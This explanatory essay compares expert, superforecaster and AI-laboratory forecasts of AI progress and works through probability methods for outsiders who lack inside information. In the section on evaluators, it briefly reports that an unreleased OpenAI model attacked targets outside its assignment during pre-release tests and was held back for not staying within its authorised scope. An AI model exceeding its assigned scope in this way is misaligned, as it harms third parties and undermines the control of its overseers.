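Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in every row. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65. But one general improvement in language models would have raised all four results, so the true factor is probably much nearer to the 2 to 4 that any single row gives. The institute also picked out these four results as surprises, so they overstate how badly the groups did on AI questions in general.

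Early in 2022, while arranging a bet with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano published odds of 8% that an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, almost exactly the experts' figure. Christiano had led a safety team at OpenAI until the year before. Yudkowsky put the chance at at least 16%, which was closer to the outcome, but he too thought a gold medal was unlikely.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If the experts were more accurate on AI, the superforecasters must have been more accurate on other topics, apparently including climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made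 with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and were more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. This would happen if people tend to enter a field because they are hopeful about it. It is weaker evidence that the AI experts knew something useful.

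Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both formulas did well because most of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat the trend formula.

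### What OpenAI knew while the tournament was running

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about halfway through the tournament, and the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and it scored 86.4% on MMLU. Someone at the company who had seen the model's early results would have had a large advantage on the MMLU question.

In the clearest case, which Karger describes in the same interview, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run up to 2024 to cost $35 million. Sam Altman later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated about $40 million, counting only hardware and energy. By either figure, OpenAI had probably exceeded the forecast for 2024 before the superforecasters finished making it.

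Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, reported in 2023 that both groups had forecast a cost of only about $100–180 million for the most expensive AI training run of 2030. A reader who checked the full results found that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion with the other group. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, so on this question the discussion had moved the better-informed group away from what happened. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument had little effect on forecasts of the large risks to humanity.

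### A result published in the last days of June

An earlier contest shows how much such scores can depend on when a company publishes. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU by the end of June 2022. When he began, the best model scored about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
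|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt, who knew the field far better than most of them, had expected an even lower score. He thought most of his colleagues would have predicted a lower score than he did.

The 50% score came from Minerva, a model that Google announced in the last two days before the deadline. The best score published before then was about 7%. If Google had waited a week, the forecast of 13% would have been too high. The date a result becomes public depends partly on when someone chooses to publish it, and only Google's researchers could have known that the forecast was about to prove far too low.

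Steinhardt's forecasts improved in mid-2022, after he corrected for the previous year's surprise. He forecast the scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. He did not mention having any inside information.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. She repeated the survey with the same wording in the summer of 2022.

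Scott Alexander scored both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the 2016 group's median dates, and six were late. The researchers had been too optimistic about games and robots and too cautious about language and programming. Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 group's median dates, and none came late. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Alexander reports that a panel of judges ruled that ChatGPT met five of the milestones. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, but the researchers' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years.

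Some of the nine milestones had already been reached when Grace surveyed researchers in 2022. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. Newspapers had reported the result, so knowing about it took no inside information. Most of the researchers worked on something else and evidently either hadn't noticed or assumed they had misread the question.

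The contrast between the two surveys is weaker than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 set was 2024, so when Alexander scored the set in 2023, no milestone could have been late. But the 2016 group's forecasts have looked worse since then. Its median date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, was 2051, and the 2022 group's was 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90. If the company's grading is sound, the 2016 group's date was 26 years too late and the 2022 group's was about two years too late.

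Small changes in wording changed the answers a lot. In 2016, the researchers gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question. For the typical milestone, the researchers of 2022 gave a date three years later than the researchers of 2016 had. Always answering "in ten years" would have moved the date by six years. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose an interval that sounds reasonable, which is close to Yudkowsky's account of the specialist who says "fifty years" whatever the year.

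Survey respondents react to large public events. AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and 2,778 researchers responded. Their median forecast for when machines would do every task better than humans was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts in the second round, held in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy institutes. At most about a fifth of them could have been insiders at an AI company, so the panel's median is weak evidence of what insiders believed.

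*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of the laboratories predict. About half of the variation in the answers is uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. The other half is disagreement between experts, which anyone who cites only "the median expert" leaves out.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct one of the early results from its expert panel. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, although the two can differ widely. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 30% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have appeared to give rapid progress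 a 30% chance. After a reader pointed this out, the institute revised the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

Few of the panel's long-range questions have come due, but early signs suggest the same pattern as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth round, concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panellists seem to agree. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by the eighth round, in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

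Panellists in the same round also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, the experts had said 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. The questions differ too much to show how far either group moved, but the superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

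The ninth and latest round covers catastrophes, cybercrime and the date when a major government will first restrict a model's release, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. These forecasts will take years to score.

It can be hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached, even when it seems to have been. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend on ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems forecast events, and estimated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026. In 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems probably had done so. If they had, extending the trend worked very well in this case.

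Others dispute this. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already objected in February that the institute's summary of the panel's views on this question left out much of the full report, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, points out that one much-cited success, in which a system's average error was 0.108 compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, came from questions whose answers were already known. A difference that small could be noise, and a system that searches the web for an old question may find the outcome. Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April 2026 with 173 bots and 297 questions about events that had not yet happened, and professional forecasters finished narrowly ahead of the bots.

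### Forecasts that expected too much

Some outsiders have also predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Metaculus, a site where volunteers make forecasts and are scored on them, has a long-running question on when "weakly general AI" will arrive. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass an American college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a form of the Turing test. In early 2025 the median forecast was a date in 2027. By late July 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered, it was August 2028. The median for the companion question on a "general AI system", which must also have expert-level knowledge and assemble a model car from a kit, moved from 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032.

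These dates moved later while AI systems were improving quickly on nearly every test. The forecasters may have learned that some requirements were harder than they looked. Or they may have kept expecting the event in about two years, just as someone waiting to roll a one on a twenty-sided die always expects to need twenty more rolls. The questions also depend on someone running the required tests on a single system, and a company gains little by doing so once its models have passed harder tests. Metaculus has a fair record on AI in general. One analysis that Alexander cites found that its forecasts on 56 AI questions beat a simple formula, though the margin was only about 70% as large as on all questions.

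Experts also overestimated what AI would do for programmers. In the first half of 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers took 19% longer with the tools. In early 2026 METR found that newer tools probably did speed up experienced developers, but by then many were unwilling to work without them, which made the comparison unreliable. The experts may therefore have been wrong mainly about when the tools would start saving time.

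AI has changed businesses more slowly than some insiders expected. In January 2025 Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, found that 40% of the largest firms were using agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A forecaster who predicted every test score correctly could still have been badly wrong about these business results.

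### The laboratories' own forecasts

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Nobody measures all the world's code, but by 10 September 2025, when the six months ended, the 90% forecast had failed on any reasonable estimate. In April 2025 Google's chief executive had said that well over 30% of the company's new code was AI-assisted, and most firms were behind Google.

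Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at several of its customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A company that had passed 90% the previous autumn would be unlikely to report "over 80%", although the phrase could include 90%. Different ways of counting may explain the difference.

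Amodei was wrong by the strict rule that Luu applied to futurists, even about his own company if we go by its published figure. But he was much less wrong than someone who expected nothing to change. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, according to the same document, so it rose past 80% within about fifteen months. Amodei, who had watched the unreleased models improve, correctly predicted how far the share would rise but was wrong about the timing.

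OpenAI did better with a target date, by its own measurements. In October 2025 Altman announced the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, but said the company might fail completely. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

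Somebody with no stake in the project had checked the Wrights' flights, but not the ZETA neutrons. OpenAI's intern has not yet had such a check. The nearest independent test used other models. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

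People who grade their own forecasts tend to be generous, even when they are candid about it. The State of AI Report (2026) scores its authors' predictions from the year before, including one that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American laboratories on a major leaderboard. The authors marked this prediction correct because a Chinese model had reached first place on a web development ranking. They conceded that this was a lead on one kind of task, so a stricter grader could have marked the prediction wrong.

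The table compares the best-known laboratory forecasts with their outcomes. These forecasts are not a fair sample, because journalists repeat the boldest ones, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate.

| Forecast or goal | Due | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, April 2024: AI probably smarter than any one person | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Hedged, and little sign of it in earnings |
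| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong in general, disputed for Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Wrong |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI matching Nobel laureates in most fields | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026: AI builds its own successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
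| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Clark's forecast, which The Decoder reported in May 2026, is the only one of these that includes probabilities, so only it could help show whether a laboratory insider is well calibrated. Nobody seems to have asked laboratory staff and outsiders the same questions and published the scores. Until somebody does, any comparison of the two groups rests on scattered cases such as these.

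People with partial access have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In mid-2022 Bill Gates, whose former company, Microsoft, was OpenAI's main investor, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam. He recalled in *The Age of AI has begun* (2023) that he had expected this to take two or three years. In September 2022 he watched OpenAI's model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

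### From internal use to release

The disclosure lag for an AI model is at least the time between its first use inside the company and the day the public hears about it. Companies have published enough dates to measure this roughly:

| Model | Known inside the company | Public announcement or release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
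| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use from 24 February 2026 | Announced on 7 April 2026, for selected organisations only | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | In internal use by 7 August 2026 | Rollout began on 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |

Astra's interval is a minimum because it starts on 7 August, the day OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI's staff must have had the model for some time by then.

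How much an outsider misses during such a gap depends on how fast the models are improving. METR measures progress by the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles every D days, a gap of g days hides an improvement by a factor of

2^(g/D)

From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled about every seven months, so outsiders missed roughly one doubling during a gap as long as GPT-4's. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months, or 122 days. At that rate, the 42-day gap for Mythos Preview gives a factor of 2^(42/122), or about 1.27. When it was first used internally, the model could therefore handle tasks about a quarter longer than the trend would have suggested to an outsider. For Astra the factor is at least 1.17.

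By this measure, an outsider in 2026 was less far behind than one in 2022, even though the technology was advancing faster. But the formula assumes steady progress, so it doesn't account for breakthroughs. It also counts the delay only from when a model is in use, although researchers learn earlier that a method works, from small experiments that may never be published.

Some models are never released in the form their makers describe. OpenAI said that the system that reached the gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 was experimental, and that it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

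### Mathematics from an unreleased model

The largest known gap is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts written by the same model, which it has not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result on where the Riemann zeta function cannot be zero and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, the subject of another Millennium problem.

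Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is much stronger evidence than a company's claim, and anyone can repeat the check. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the theorem the manuscript claims to prove. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and The Next Web notes that the Hodge proof did not come from the standard procedure. By 7 October, outside mathematicians had had one day to examine the collection. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, will not consider a solution until two years after its publication in a recognised journal, and then only if mathematicians have generally accepted it.

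Several outside forecasts depend on the outcome. LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the fifteen years or so, that is about 6% a year:

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

The experts presumably thought success less likely in the early years than in the later ones, so they would have given it less than a 6% chance by September 2026. The researchers Grace surveyed for AI Impacts in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those she surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. If even a few of the manuscripts are as good as OpenAI claims, both dates were far too late.

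This would show how much a few people inside OpenAI could have improved on the panel's forecast during the summer of 2026, when only they had the model. It would not show that the experts had been careless. They gave the Millennium problem better-than-even odds within fifteen years, when many mathematicians would have given lower odds, and one early success is compatible with a 6% chance.

### What companies and evaluators disclose

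Outsiders now see more of what happens inside the laboratories than they did in 2022, mainly through system cards. A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, the tests it went through and the risks found. The dates for GPT-4's training and for the first internal use of Mythos Preview come from system cards. However, a card usually appears on the day the model is announced, so outsiders learn only then how long the model had existed without their knowledge.

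Outside evaluators often test models before the public can use them. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced it, and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. METR could conclude only that the model handled tasks of at least 16 hours, because its tests contain too few longer ones to measure beyond that. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web reported these findings on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

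Such evaluators have partial access, but they usually can't say what they know. An outsider who asks them how close a breakthrough is may get a careful non-answer and can infer little from it.

Companies have also begun to report on their internal work between releases. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision, and put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, but these summaries are not public. Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

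Nearly all of this concerns existing models and their dangers. The companies do not publish which training runs failed or which new methods worked in small trials, the facts that would most help an outsider judge what is a year or two away.

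## Calculating how confident an outsider can be

An outsider who predicts that a project won't succeed for twenty years has to decide how much the facts they can't see should lower their confidence. Arithmetic shows how much each assumption matters and which conclusions don't follow from the famous cases, though it can't replace those facts.

### What four failures can show

Michael Aird guesses that the defenders of the argument from past surprises either searched for bad forecasts or picked the ones that suited them from many they already knew. He therefore thinks their four cases reveal little about how often experts are right. A calculation shows how far his objection holds.

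Let N be the number of confident dismissals that such a search could turn up, and e the share of them that were wrong. The expected number of failures is N × e. Suppose N is 1,000, an invented figure. If e is 1%, the expected number is ten, and the chance of at least four failures is 99%. If e is 99%, that chance is practically 100%. Finding four failures therefore multiplies the odds of a 99% error rate, relative to a 1% rate, by only 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

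Four dismissals drawn at random would be very different evidence. The chance that all four were wrong would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if experts erred 1% of the time, and 0.99⁴, or 96%, if they erred 99% of the time. One reader told Aird that small samples can be very useful, because someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot by weighing one. Aird agreed, but the jelly baby has to be picked at random. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi are in the sample only because they later succeeded, and nobody could have selected them on that basis beforehand.

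Aird's objection depends on N being large. If only 100 confident dismissals were available to search, an error rate of 1% would produce four or more failures less than 2% of the time, so finding four would be strong evidence against a rate that low. Nobody has counted the dismissals, though there are surely far more than 100. But even if N is 1,000, the four cases are evidence against near-infallibility, because experts who erred only once in 1,000 dismissals would have less than a 2% chance of four or more failures. That is almost enough to support Toby Ord's advice not to bet our lives on expert denials, and Aird thinks the cases should shift the views of anyone who began by assuming that experts are almost certainly right.

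Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' study of abrupt jumps, replied that even hand-picked cases are useful if they come from a small enough set. If there are about 100 important technologies, including aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, then at least 2% of them took almost the whole world by complete surprise. Kokotajlo thought both might rank among the top 20, which would make the share 10% of that group. Aird called this a good point but said it applied to the most important technologies, whereas Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seem to be writing about technology in general.

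If we accept that both were complete surprises, the past rate was at least 2%, because further research can add surprises to the list but can't remove these two. The 2% is less certain as a forecast. If every important technology has the same unknown chance of surprising the world, two cases in 100 are compatible with a chance from about 0.2% to 7%.

The 2% also applies only if a breakthrough happens. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance that it will both arrive and astonish nearly everyone is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. An outsider who says it won't arrive in that time is much more likely than that to be wrong, because the forecast would also fail if the breakthrough came and others had expected it.

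### Why most dismissals can be right when most breakthroughs were dismissed

Suppose that specialists give their opinion of 1,000 technologies, 20 of which are within two years of a breakthrough. They call 16 of those 20 distant. They also call 931 of the other 980 distant. All the counts are invented:

| | Within two years | Further off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called distant | 16 | 931 | 947 |
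| Not called distant | 4 | 49 | 53 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In the same table, a historian who starts from the 20 breakthroughs will find that specialists dismissed 80% of them shortly before they happened, while an outsider who starts from the 947 dismissals will find that 98.3% were right.

In general, let b be the share of technologies that are close, s the share of close ones that specialists call distant, and t the share of distant ones that they call distant. The chance that a technology is close, given that specialists call it distant, is

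b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × t)

In the table b is 2%, s is 80% and t is 95%, which gives 1.7%. The specialists' testimony barely changed the outsider's initial estimate of 2%, as Yudkowsky claims. The technology is still very probably distant, because most of the technologies in the table are.

The result therefore depends mainly on b. Suppose the specialists are just as poor at telling close technologies from distant ones, but one in five of the technologies they are discussing is close. The same formula then gives 17%. So denials from equally uninformative experts can deserve very different levels of trust, depending on the technology.

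People who call a technology close do no better in this table. Specialists called 53 technologies close, and 49 of those were distant. When a specialist calls a technology close, the chance that it is close rises from 2% to 7.5%, which is a real improvement but a poor basis for confidence.

### When a forecast should not shorten

Forecasters who say "twenty years" decade after decade may be making no mistake, for the same reason that someone waiting to roll a one on a twenty-sided die always expects to need twenty more rolls. Let x be the average number of rolls this takes. One roll is always needed. In 19 cases out of 20 it fails, leaving the roller exactly where they started, so

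x = 1 + (19/20)x

and x is 20, however many rolls have already failed. (The chance of success passes one half at the fourteenth roll, because a few very long waits pull the average up.)

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay disliked this comparison because people can learn more about a technology by studying it, but can't learn anything about a fair die by watching it. What they learn determines which way the forecast should move. Suppose the game requires three ones, and everyone can see how many have come up. The expected wait starts at 60 rolls, then falls to 40 after the first one and to 20 after the second. A forecaster who kept saying 60 would be ignoring visible progress.

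Failures can also make the expected wait longer. Suppose the die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 200. The expected wait is 110 rolls at the start. After 40 failures, the chance that it has 20 sides has fallen to 14%, and the expected wait has risen to about 176 more rolls. Forecasts of fusion power moved later between 1993 and 2013 in roughly this way, as researchers discovered that the problem was harder than they had hoped.

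An unchanging forecast is reasonable only if outsiders learn nothing new about progress or difficulty. This is often nearly true of secret projects. When results are public, not having looked at them is a poor excuse for leaving a forecast unchanged.

### Breakthroughs that may already have happened

An outsider who asks when something will happen can overlook the possibility that it already has. Let h be the chance per year that the breakthrough occurs, treated as a constant rate, and L the disclosure lag in years. If outsiders have heard nothing by today, the breakthrough did not happen more than L years ago, because they would know by now. It could have happened at any time since. The probability that it did is

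1 − exp(−hL)

where exp(−hL) is the chance of getting through L years without the event.

This example uses an invented h of 0.05, or about one breakthrough every twenty years. If the lag is 4.7 years, roughly the time it took to convince the last French doubters of the Wrights, hL is 0.235 and an outsider who says "it does not exist yet" has about a 21% chance of already being wrong. If the lag is half a year, a little less than the gap between the training and the release of GPT-4, the chance is about 2.5%.

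The lag before outsiders learn of an invention adds to the risk in any forecast. If a technology is invented at a constant rate of h per year and the news takes L years to reach outsiders, the chance that it already exists or will be invented within T years is 1 − exp(−h(L + T)). With h = 0.05, a forecast of "not within two years" has a 9.5% chance of failing if the news arrives instantly, and a 28% chance if it takes 4.7 years.

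Nobody knows in advance how long a particular secret will last. If the lag is uncertain, the probability that the breakthrough has already happened becomes

1 − 1/A

where A is the average of exp(hL) over the possible lags. Suppose nine secrets in ten come out after half a year and one in ten lasts 16 years, about as long as differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden. A is then 1.145, and the probability is 13%, compared with 2.5% if every secret lasted half a year. A small chance of very long secrecy accounts for most of the risk.

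The formula assumes that h was the same throughout the lag, which is often wrong. If serious work began only three years ago, nobody can have been hiding a result for 16 years.

### Doubt about the forecast itself

Forecasters usually calculate a probability from a model of the problem, and the model may omit something decisive, as J. W. Campbell's model of a Moon flight did. The calculated probability doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong.

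Let p be the probability that the forecaster has calculated, d the chance that decisive facts are missing, and r the probability of the event if they are. The overall probability is

(1 − d) × p + d × r

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider puts the chance of a breakthrough within ten years at 2%, but sees a 20% chance of lacking facts that would raise it to 25%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.066, or 6.6%, more than three times the original forecast. The possibility of missing facts accounts for 5 of the 6.6 percentage points.

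Refining the 2% barely helps, because even if the calculation gave 0.1% instead, the overall figure would still be 5.1%. To justify an overall figure of 1%, the outsider would have to reduce the doubt to less than 4%, for instance by consulting people who know the unpublished results.

A long record of similar forecasts could also justify a low figure. By the calculation used earlier for cars without a fatal crash, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 comparable dismissals, all of them correct. None of the scored collections contains close to 300 dated dismissals.

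The same correction lowers a confident forecast of success. Suppose an enthusiast calculates a 95% chance of success within ten years, with the same 20% chance that decisive facts are missing and the same 25% chance of success if they are. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81. The correction moves both forecasts towards r, so r should be based on the rate at which technologies of that general kind arrive. A forecaster who has already allowed for missing facts shouldn't apply the correction again.

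### What false certainty costs

Saying 2% when the right figure is 6.6% may seem a small error. The Brier score treats it as one. The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, does not. For a forecast p, the penalty is

−ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a lower penalty is better. A forecast of 10% for something that then happens costs 2.3 points. A forecast of 1% costs 4.6, one of 0.1% costs 6.9, and a forecast of zero costs an infinite amount. The rule resembles the position of a gambler who splits all her money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her probabilities. If she puts nothing on the outcome that occurs, she has nothing left to bet with.

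The table shows the average penalty under both rules when the true chance is 6.6%:

| Stated probability | Average logarithmic penalty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | 0.066 |
| 0.1% | 0.457 | 0.066 |
| 2% | 0.277 | 0.064 |
| 6.6% | 0.243 | 0.062 |
| 25% | 0.360 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |

A forecaster who says "impossible" does nearly as well on the Brier score as one who gives the correct probability of 6.6%. However, lowering the forecast from 6.6% to 0.1% nearly doubles the average penalty under the logarithmic score.

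Overestimating a risk also hurts a forecaster's logarithmic score. A forecast of 25% scores worse than one of 2%, and a forecaster who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything scores worse than one who says 0.1%. So an outsider who has learned that experts are unreliable can't safely default to 50%.

The right scoring rule depends on what the forecast is for. Someone deciding whether to buy shares in a battery company can reasonably treat an error of a few percentage points as minor. The same error is serious when a government is deciding whether to prepare for a new weapon, because a government that treats a small risk as zero won't prepare.

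### Laplace's rule

None of these calculations supplies the first probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a way to get one from almost no knowledge. He asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and started by assuming that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

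For a technology that people have tried and failed to build for n years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that they will succeed in the next year. The chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m/(n + m + 1)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. Davidson counted from 1956, when AI research began as a field, so there had been 64 years of failure by 2020. The chance of AGI was then 1/66 in the next year and 16/81, or about 20%, by 2036.

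Davidson rejects this result because the rule would have been too optimistic in 1956. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, but people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

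Davidson extends the criticism to a common rule of thumb, that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Under this rule, a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for about one more. Most people would expect longer, because they know how long buildings usually last.

### Davidson's starting points for an outsider

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces the 50% with a lower figure, f, for the chance of success in the first year of serious work. In the version he uses most, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is

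m/(1/f − 1 + n + m)

If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. If f is 1/300, it gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. For AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, the results are:

| Chance in the first year (f) | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.52% |

To choose f, Davidson looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for having listed only successes, he got estimates between 1/300 and 1/50. About one in 170 well-known mathematical conjectures is solved each year, though he thought this class the least relevant. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. He called all of these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range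 from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

He then tried counting effort instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total research ever done counts as a trial, a fast-growing field has more trials per year, and the central estimate rises from about 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system counts as a trial, the estimate rises to 15%. He combined these approaches, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other plausible choices gave results from 1% to 18%.

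Past failure is weaker evidence than people often suppose. If f is 1/1,000, 64 years without success reduce the yearly chance only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064, because someone who started with that estimate would not have expected success so soon. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate work since then, changes little. Davidson weighted the earlier years by how much technological progress they contained and found they were worth only about 139 modern years. With f at 1/300, including them lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.1%.

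A sceptic who says 1% must therefore rely mainly on a belief that, from the start, the task looked likely to take something like a thousand years. Failure affects optimists more. For example, someone who began with Laplace's 50% a year has to come down to 1/66.

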